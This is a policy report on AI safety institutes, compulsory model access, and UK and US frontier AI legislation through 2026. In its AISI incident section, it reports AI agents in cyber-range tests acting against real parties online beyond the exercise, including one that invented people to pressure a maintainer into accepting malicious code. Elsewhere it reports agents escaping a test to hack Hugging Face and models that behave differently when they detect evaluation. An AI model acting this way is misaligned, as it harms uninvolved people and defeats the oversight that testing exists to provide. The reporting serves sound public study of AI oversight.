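# Giving AI safety institutes legal powers: compulsory model access, disclosure duties and safe harbours in frontier AI legislation

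## What AI safety institutes do, and what legal powers would add

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in the same week of November 2023, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has no legal power to make a company share a model. Its US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and also works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI is the US body's third name in three years; for most of 2025 and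 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Legislators in several countries have proposed or passed laws that would make some of this cooperation mandatory. The proposals differ in which models they cover, how much a tester can see, and, most of all, what the government may do with the results.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) distinguishes frontier AI from conventional tools by its ability to serve many purposes instead of one specific task. The same model may draft a contract, write software and answer questions about virology, so its developer cannot list in advance everything a user might do with it.

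"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so each law sets its own threshold, the test that decides whether the law applies to a given model or company. A threshold can depend on what a model can do, or on the developer's revenue or spending. Many frontier AI laws start with training compute.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights. During training, computers run text through the model in fragments called tokens, measure how badly the model predicts each next token, and adjust the weights to shrink the error. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per weight per token. Two of these (a multiplication and an addition) go into the prediction, and about four into working out the adjustment. Hence:

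training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^25, operations. Training one with 400 billion weights on 42 trillion tokens takes about 10^26. Using 10,000 specialised chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the smaller training run would take about a month and the larger nearly ten months.

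Two training-compute thresholds recur throughout frontier AI legislation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", while California's frontier AI law of 2025 starts at 10^26, so some models fall under only the EU threshold. Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an outsider can check the estimate against the number of chips and the hours they ran. But compute does not measure how dangerous a model is. Better training methods can give a smaller model abilities that once required a larger one, while its training compute stays below the threshold.

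### What testers look for

The basic unit of an institute's work is the evaluation, a thorough assessment of those properties of a system that bear on safety. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out the British institute's remit, listed four priorities:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether the model would help someone commit cybercrime, acquire weapons, or misuse biology or chemistry.
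- **Societal impacts:** bias, manipulation, psychological effects and damage to trust in institutions. Testers study some of these only after release, from usage data and incident reports.
- **System safety and security:** whether the developer's safeguards hold when someone attacks them, and how well the developer protects the model from theft.
- **Loss of control:** whether the model can deceive the people who operate it, copy itself without help, or adapt when they try to intervene.

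AISI's current list is similar to this one but gives more weight to the last item. The AI Security Institute's website includes research on how to oversee a system that is "somewhat misaligned", meaning one that does not reliably behave as its makers intended. The US centre has a narrower brief. NIST directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, a task the British paper does not include.

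Testing has become harder as developers have moved from chatbots to agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. In the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluation, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking went through may pass an agent that made a serious mistake along the way. The tester needs a record of every step, which the developer often holds.

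The 2023 policy paper gave two reasons for a government to do this work. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, so outsiders could not verify the results, and tests related to national security require secret knowledge that only governments have. The paper also acknowledged that evaluations may not reveal the full extent of a model's abilities, and said the institute would neither certify a system as safe nor take responsibility for any decision to release one.

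### Levels of access

Pre-deployment access means that outside testers can use a model before its developer releases it. These arrangements vary widely, and what testers can find out depends on which one the developer grants.

At the lowest level of access, the tester sends queries to the version that is public or about to be released, with all its safeguards in place. This shows how the product responds to ordinary customers and how well it resists hostile ones, but it reveals much less about what knowledge the model contains. If a model refuses to answer a thousand questions about a dangerous pathogen, the tester learns that the safeguards work against those thousand wordings, but the model may still contain the knowledge and reveal it in response to a better-phrased request.

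To measure a model's underlying ability, testers need a version without safeguards. The developer can switch off the filters around the model or supply a copy that it never trained to refuse. The result matters because safeguards fail, and because anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after an open release, can remove the safeguards. Testers with both versions can also see how much the safeguards reduce the danger.

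A developer's internal documents, such as its test results, description of the training process and deployment plans, show what the company knew and how carefully it looked for problems. A tester can use them to check a published safety claim against the work behind it, or to notice that the company left a test with worrying results out of its public report. AISI already gets some of this material by agreement, and describes its view of companies' development methods as "privileged". But the documents cover only what the company chose to examine.

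The deepest access is to the model's weights, either as a copy or through a secure connection to the developer's machines. A tester with the weights can train the model further, as a well-funded attacker with a stolen copy would, and see how far its abilities rise. The 2023 policy paper listed secure methods of training models further on sensitive data among the tools the institute might build. Weights also let researchers study the model's internal computations as well as its answers. Developers have good reason to resist giving this access because the weights are their most valuable property and every extra copy gives thieves another target.

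Even this level of access does not guarantee a true result. Some recent models detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that full access to weights and training logs does not solve that problem. If that is right, stronger access rights would improve the evidence but not settle what it proves. A more immediate problem for legislators is that a law granting "access" without specifying the kind may leave testers with little more access than a customer has.

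### How the two institutes began, and their changes of name

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, as the first international AI Safety Summit closed at Bletchley Park. The institute put the Frontier AI Taskforce, then four months old, "on a permanent footing", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. That footing was administrative, and the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is still a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology by its own description.

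The US had announced its AI safety institute a day earlier, on 1 November, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) placed the institute within NIST and tied its work to an executive order President Biden had signed that week.

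Both bodies dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's institute the AI Security Institute. It gained a team on criminal misuse and was explicitly not to focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which listed biased outputs and discrimination among the evaluation priorities, though the work on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control did continue.

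The US change followed on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. He complained of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The centre nevertheless stayed within NIST and kept its voluntary agreements. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre's list of tasks is almost word for word the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST's older news items still use the name CAISI.

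The British institute is now much larger than its US counterpart. AISI reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The US centre receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the British budget. The Associated Press also reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST has listed guidance on incident response under the centre's newest name, so publication has not stopped entirely.

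### Five powers that "statutory footing" can mean

Politicians who want to strengthen an institute often propose putting it on a statutory footing, which means giving it a basis in legislation. The phrase can refer to any of five powers, and a law can grant one without the others.

**Permanence and funding.** An act can establish the institute and provide for its budget, so that a minister or president cannot close it simply by deciding to. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued for this in January 2026. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that it is "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". On 25 June a House Science panel advanced his bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Events at the centre this year rather support his argument.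 One director lost the job within days of starting, the next resigned after a few months, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. A statute could make some of this harder, but it would not secure the money by itself, since Congress authorises and provides spending in separate steps.

A **right to information** obliges a developer to hand over documents, test results or incident reports. It may also require the developer to write something new, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. With a safety case, the developer must show why the system is safe, whereas with an ordinary request for documents, officials have to look for the risks themselves.

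**A right to test** would compel developers to give access to their models before deployment. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for a framework under which developers may voluntarily offer the government early access to certain models, and it rules out any compulsory licence. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require access. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests.

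**The power to block release.** If an institute can test a model but not block its release, the developer can release it even after the institute reports a serious danger. Legal authority to forbid or delay release would let the institute prevent this, but it also raises the question of what happens when testing is slow. The Gottheimer bill would generally make release depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations, but would let the developer go ahead if the government missed its own deadline.

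**The power to punish**, through fines or other penalties, gives a developer a reason to comply when compliance is burdensome. It can also give the developer a reason not to report its mistakes, so legislators often pair penalties with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a party from liability, penalty or disclosure if it meets stated conditions. For instance, a developer that promptly reports a flaw in its safeguards might avoid a fine for it.

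Parliament could grant the first power without any of the others. Suppose it passed an act that only established AISI and granted it £66 million a year. No minister could abolish the institute without returning to Parliament, but a developer could still legally refuse to show it a model, decline to answer its letters and release the model the next day. AISI is in much the same position today, except that its money and long-term commitments come from ministers rather than an act. Its access depends on goodwill, which came under strain in 2026 when, according to reports cited in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. The Commons committee's list of what voluntary cooperation fails to guarantee closely matches the middle three powers: disclosure of incidents,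 access to new models before release, and action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's.

A technical institute investigates and advises, while a regulator applies binding rules and can impose consequences on those who break them. The first institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, were all technical and had no regulatory powers, according to an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report that the law firm Burges Salmon summarised in 2024. The 2023 policy paper states that the British institute "is not a regulator", and the campaign group ControlAI wants Parliament to change that.

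The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, has legal powers. It reviews evidence before a medical device reaches the market, and can later order label changes, issue a recall or withdraw the authorisation. Rost rates its accountability regime for AI devices as strong because all three parts of accountability function: the regulator can see what the company did, require it to justify itself, and act on the answer. An institute that relies on agreements can see some of what a company did, but has little ability to require a justification or act on it. The comparison is somewhat favourable to the FDA because, according to Rost, most of the 1,250 or more AI devices it had authorised by early 2025 were narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess, and none used generative AI.

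A government can also divide the five powers among several bodies. The Gottheimer bill has the Commerce Department write the rules and the National Security Agency examine the models, and a British law could similarly leave testing to AISI and let a minister decide whether to stop a release. Whichever body holds them, the powers apply only within the state's jurisdiction. The Commons committee notes that most of the advanced models come from firms based in the United States and China, beyond the UK's legal reach. A British duty to submit models for testing would therefore have to be a condition of something those firms want from Britain, most obviously the right to sell there.

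## How voluntary access worked, and how it was interrupted in 2026

The British and US institutes test models under agreements that developers are free to refuse. For two years those agreements gave the institutes early access to most of the leading Western models.

### What developers agreed to

The US centre announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

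The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterwards, and do related research with the companies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and testing can take place in classified settings. By that date the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased.

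That description leaves much to the developer. It includes no minimum notice period, no guaranteed level of access, and no commitment to hold back a release if the evaluators find something alarming. "Frequently" also means "not always", and the company decides each time.

AISI's arrangements are similar. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that the institute received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a Lords minister saying on 16 June that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have both Mythos and Fable before their release. These are Anthropic's most capable models. The company restricts Mythos to approved organisations and offers Fable, which has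 stricter safeguards, to the general public.

### What the tests found

Early access gives a government time to prepare. In spring 2026, a week after Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, ministers wrote to British business leaders with AISI's assessment of it. AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had tested before, according to the UK government's *AI cyber threats*. The institute also estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, instead of every eight as before. Without access, the government would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account of how dangerous the model was.

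The most striking result came in July, and AISI had not been looking for it. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an AI agent works through a hacking challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in all. In ten of those runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions:

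| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

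The table shows a much higher share of runs for Mythos 5 (nine in 43, or about one in five) than for GPT-5.6 Sol (one in 35), but the Mythos 5 runs were not independent of one another. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, which left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The comparison therefore needs some caution, and nine in 43 can't be treated as the rate at which the model misbehaves.

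The test conditions also contributed. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block requests for help with hacking. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also broke out of the exercise in runs with correct instructions. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed the situation was fictional.

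A tester with an ordinary customer's access would probably have seen none of this, because the behaviour appeared in agents that worked for long periods with tools, an internet connection and no cyber filters. eWeek concludes that any legal duty to submit a model for testing would have to specify whether it covers the model alone or the model working as an agent with credentials and network access.

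The episode is also awkward for the testers, because the behaviour began on 25 July and the AI Security Institute (AISI) did not notice it until the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving one of its machines. Staff then shut down every run within an hour. AISI has since promised tighter network controls, live monitoring of tests, and checks that each task can be solved by permitted means. It also plans an outside review by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A developer that dislikes these precautions can currently withhold its model. A law compelling it to hand over a version without safeguards would also need to set standards for the government's own laboratory.

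There is less evidence of what developers changed as a result of institute testing. NIST credits its agreements with "voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* reports that Anthropic opened an inquiry after the July incident and announced new safety work with independent evaluators. This suggests that the companies took the findings seriously, but it does not show how many of the flaws they fixed or whether any finding delayed a release.

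### The US executive order of 2 June 2026

While CAISI was adding developers to its list, the White House was preparing a separate route for government testing. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology figures had reportedly telephoned him (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June (Federal Register, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

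The main change was a shorter government review. The May draft allowed up to 90 days and the signed order up to 30, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

The order left the details to a voluntary framework, which agencies had until 1 August to design, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST among those agencies. The NSA administers classified benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and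 the government gets time to examine a model before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls this the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before deployment, which may be true of the White House, but CAISI had been doing such evaluations for some time.

Accounts differ on when the 30 days end. The Washington Examiner says they come before a model's wider release. BGR reads them as coming before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", who use it early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. If BGR is right, the public could wait considerably longer than 30 days, because the partners' early access would follow the government's.

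Developers that take part get some protection. NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes terms that subject the government's access to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, nondisclosure and the risk of leaks by insiders. The order sets no penalty for staying out and imposes no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. It also does not let officials hold back a model that worries them.

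Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration found another way to do that. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied export controls, which restrict the technologies foreigners may receive, to Anthropic's two newest models. One of them, Fable 5, had been on sale for three days. In a letter, Lutnick told the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", including its own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

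Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A letter from five senators describes what followed (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The government had cited an undisclosed security concern, which it later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of trusted partners, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. OpenAI also restricted the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with officials.

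The senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but objected that its process had no published standards. They asked which legal authorities the government meant to rely on, what evidence a company could offer in its defence, how it could appeal, and whether officials had used the threat of export controls to make developers alter their models. As a remedy, they proposed a statutory framework. This argument for legislation differs from the usual one about safety. The US government could already take a model off the market, and with a statute, developers would know when and how it might do so.

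The June ban extended to cyber defenders in partner countries (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026), and as worded, it would also have covered British testers. At a meeting in Seoul the following month, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action (Yoo, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*, 2026).

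The voluntary process did go ahead. Google said it was taking part when it announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, but gave no date for a public release, according to the Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026).

### How the administration sidelined CAISI

CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little effect on these decisions, even though the centre sits inside the department that issued the June directive and had apparently tested the model days earlier. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

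By then the centre had already suffered several setbacks. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's head. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department removed a section on the new testing agreements from its website without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments.

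The centre was also short of money. Transformer puts its funds for the year at about $15 million, from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. It reports that AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

Transformer's comparison of results is less convincing, because public documents are a poor measure of CAISI's work. The OpenAI and Anthropic documents that list AISI's discoveries include none by CAISI, but CAISI can test in classified settings and could no longer publish its assessments. According to Transformer's sources, CAISI continued to test models as before, with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington.

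CAISI's more basic problem is that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has to act on its findings, and a bill to put it into law would mostly preserve what it does now. AISI has no regulatory powers either, but according to Transformer it has more influence within its own government. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Much of the difference between the two institutes comes from political support, which a statute cannot provide.

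### The interruption of British access

On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, initially for vetted American organisations only. The Financial Times then reported that AISI had not tested it before launch. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute in this way, but TNW had not independently verified the FT's story.

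AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the central fact in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee with responsibility for business and trade. Anthropic had made clear, he wrote, that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter, in which de Zoete added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the same month. Other developers' models were therefore still arriving. (Byrne had an access problem of his own. In a letter of 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request to meet it.)

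The reason Anthropic left AISI out is unconfirmed. Some officials in London suspected that the US government had asked it to, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which relays the FT's report. Anthropic declined to comment, but it had said at the launch that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible, at home and abroad. That is consistent with the suspicion but does not prove it. The FT had already reported in August that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models.

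Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. It cited two unnamed sources, a senior US official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official later confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House immediately responded. The account therefore has support from officials in both countries, but no government or company had acknowledged the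 request on the record when these reports appeared.

The US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Astra, unless the US had finished its own review each time. The request, as reported, was for American testers to have access first and partners afterwards. In practice, such a delay may differ little from a refusal, because British testers lose their chance to examine a model before the public gets it if the developer releases it soon after the US review ends.

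On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was conducting "rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Infosecurity Magazine reported that testing had resumed after the Trump administration blocked all testers outside the US. Neither claim is well established, because ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access and AISI had tested Astra only weeks before. Argon is also a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so AISI's testing of Argon does not show that it also gained access to Mythos 5.1. Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but The Indian Express also quotes him as saying that a country relying on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

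### What the record supports

Defenders of voluntary access can cite a minister's description of AISI, in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*, as one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before deployment. That may overstate AISI's reach, since Narayan's list in July named only Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, but those three make most of the leading Western models. Developers also gave AISI unusually deep access by letting it turn off their filters, which a company under legal compulsion might resist unless the law explicitly required it. Mythos 5.1 is the only model that officials have confirmed AISI missed, and the institute was testing other new models within six weeks.

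The argument against voluntary access is that AISI had no say in these decisions. Anthropic could exclude it without giving a reason. The US government could bar all foreign users overnight, and it reportedly asked two companies to make British testers wait. AISI had done nothing to justify losing access. Its July tests had just produced some of the clearest evidence anywhere of how Mythos 5 behaves without its filters, but it did not get access to the next version of the model.

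The institute had wide access through goodwill in ordinary times, but nothing guaranteed that access when a model became politically sensitive, when an independent assessment is most useful. A UK statute might have prevented the interruption, but that depends partly on who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1, because British law could not bind the White House.

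## United Kingdom: proposals for a frontier AI law

Labour promised binding rules for frontier AI developers before it won the 2024 general election. More than two years later, and under a different prime minister, Britain has no such law. Parliamentary committees, think tanks and a campaign group have drawn up their own proposals. Most would create powers that AISI lacks but give them to another body.

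### What the government has committed itself to

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but did not specify what those companies would have to do. Lawyers expected a dedicated AI bill to follow. None came under Keir Starmer, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, and there was no progress when Andy Burnham succeeded him in 2026.

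By autumn 2025 ministers were emphasising the role of existing regulators. In a written answer of 17 September 2025, recorded in Hansard, Kanishka Narayan said that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". Under that approach, a medical regulator would assess an AI tool that reads scans and a financial regulator would assess one that approves loans, but neither would be responsible for a general-purpose model that both tools were built on. Because Narayan referred only to "most" systems, his answer left open the possibility of a frontier law but did not commit the government to one.

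On 10 December 2025 a minister told MPs that the government's approach to AI laws sought to balance growth and safety (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025). The minister's concrete proposal, an "AI growth lab", would let businesses try out new products under modified regulations while regulators watched, but it would not give anyone access to an unreleased frontier model.

Some of the government's supporters thought this could not last. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander of Cleveden said the only question about cross-sectoral regulation was when it would come. She cited that week's US executive order, which she described as compelling developers to submit frontier models for review, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Review under the order was in fact voluntary, so the United States was not as far ahead of Britain as she suggested.

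Security incidents in July 2026 increased the pressure for legislation. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI agents that had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether they were adequate, and whether the government was considering statutory requirements for developers. Later that month more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that could overpower human control. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

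In October Narayan promised greater safeguards, but Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, questioned whether the pledges went far enough. The pledges did not include a frontier AI law in force or a bill before Parliament, and on 18 November a Commons committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

Burnham gave the fullest recent statement of the government's position on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. He read from a letter in which AISI said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the institute was "highly uncertain" about this. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he then said he wanted other countries to agree that developers should tell governments and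 the public about risks and report incidents swiftly, and that independent experts should be able to check how well companies manage those risks. He also wanted AI systems kept under human control and away from bad actors.

These aims overlap considerably with what supporters of a British law want, but Burnham presented them as terms for an international agreement. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027, at the end of Britain's year as chair. The plan depends on US support, but President Trump has so far dismissed the need for international guardrails, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* notes.

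At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered developers AISI's help in evaluating their models. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that AISI is also expected to publish proposed international technical standards. Developers can decline the help, and the standards will not be binding unless a law or treaty adopts them.

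### The Commons committee's AI Safety and Security Bill

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has made the most detailed proposal for a domestic law. It opened its inquiry on 13 October 2026 by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind responded to their evidence the same day, and AISI and senior officials appeared last, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its report on 18 November.

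Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to an account of the report by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. Former employees also described commercial pressures and contracts that discouraged staff from raising concerns. The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards:

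| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Ministers set the limits and answer to Parliament for them |
| Access to models | Statutory powers, with meaningful access for independent evaluators |
| Verification of safety claims | A regulator that can require independent checks |
| Training, internal use and containment | Controls that apply before a model's release |
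| Safety evidence before release | Mandatory assessments under independent scrutiny |
| Incident reporting | A duty to report incidents and near misses |
| Power to stop | Authority to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment |
| Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards for models that nobody can recall |
| Liability and redress | Clear responsibility across the supply chain and routes to compensation |
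| Whistleblowers | Protected channels for staff who raise concerns |

To close these gaps, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a running service if its risks could not be controlled. AISI would give technical evidence to ministers, who would decide which risks society should accept, and the regulator would enforce their decisions.

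The power over training goes furthest. A model can cause harm before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face attack during a test. A law that applies only at release would not cover such incidents, or a model that a developer uses internally for months before selling it. But a regulator can pause a training run only if it knows about the run in time, and many important runs will take place abroad.

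A developer that had passed an assessment would need a new one after any material change in the system's capabilities, safeguards or use, and the regulator could restrict the service if the developer could not control the risk. This suits agents well, because a chatbot that answers questions safely may become much more dangerous when its developer connects it to a customer's email and passwords, even if the weights stay the same. It would be difficult to define "material" so that it covers such a change but not every weekly software update.

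The committee does not expect targeted rules to be enough, so it also proposes a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. A general duty covers dangers that Parliament did not foresee, but a developer may find out only afterwards, from a court or a regulator, what it should have done.

The current session runs into 2027, so the committee's timetable would not produce a first draft of the law before then. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a formal reply would be due in mid-January 2027. Twelve days after the report, Burnham gave evidence endorsing incident reporting and independent checks in principle, but as aims for the G20. The committee had anticipated this and insisted that pursuing an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. It also wants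 ministers to publish their negotiating objectives within three months.

### How other proposals compare

In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, had similarly called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when harms emerged, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Those powers centre on release and what follows it, whereas the Commons committee would also let its regulator act during training.

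*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 14 September 2026, started from different problems, including sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition. It calls for a law across all sectors, with demands on developers that rise with the risk of their systems, and a single body to coordinate regulation. The committee also observes that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent the release of a dangerous one.

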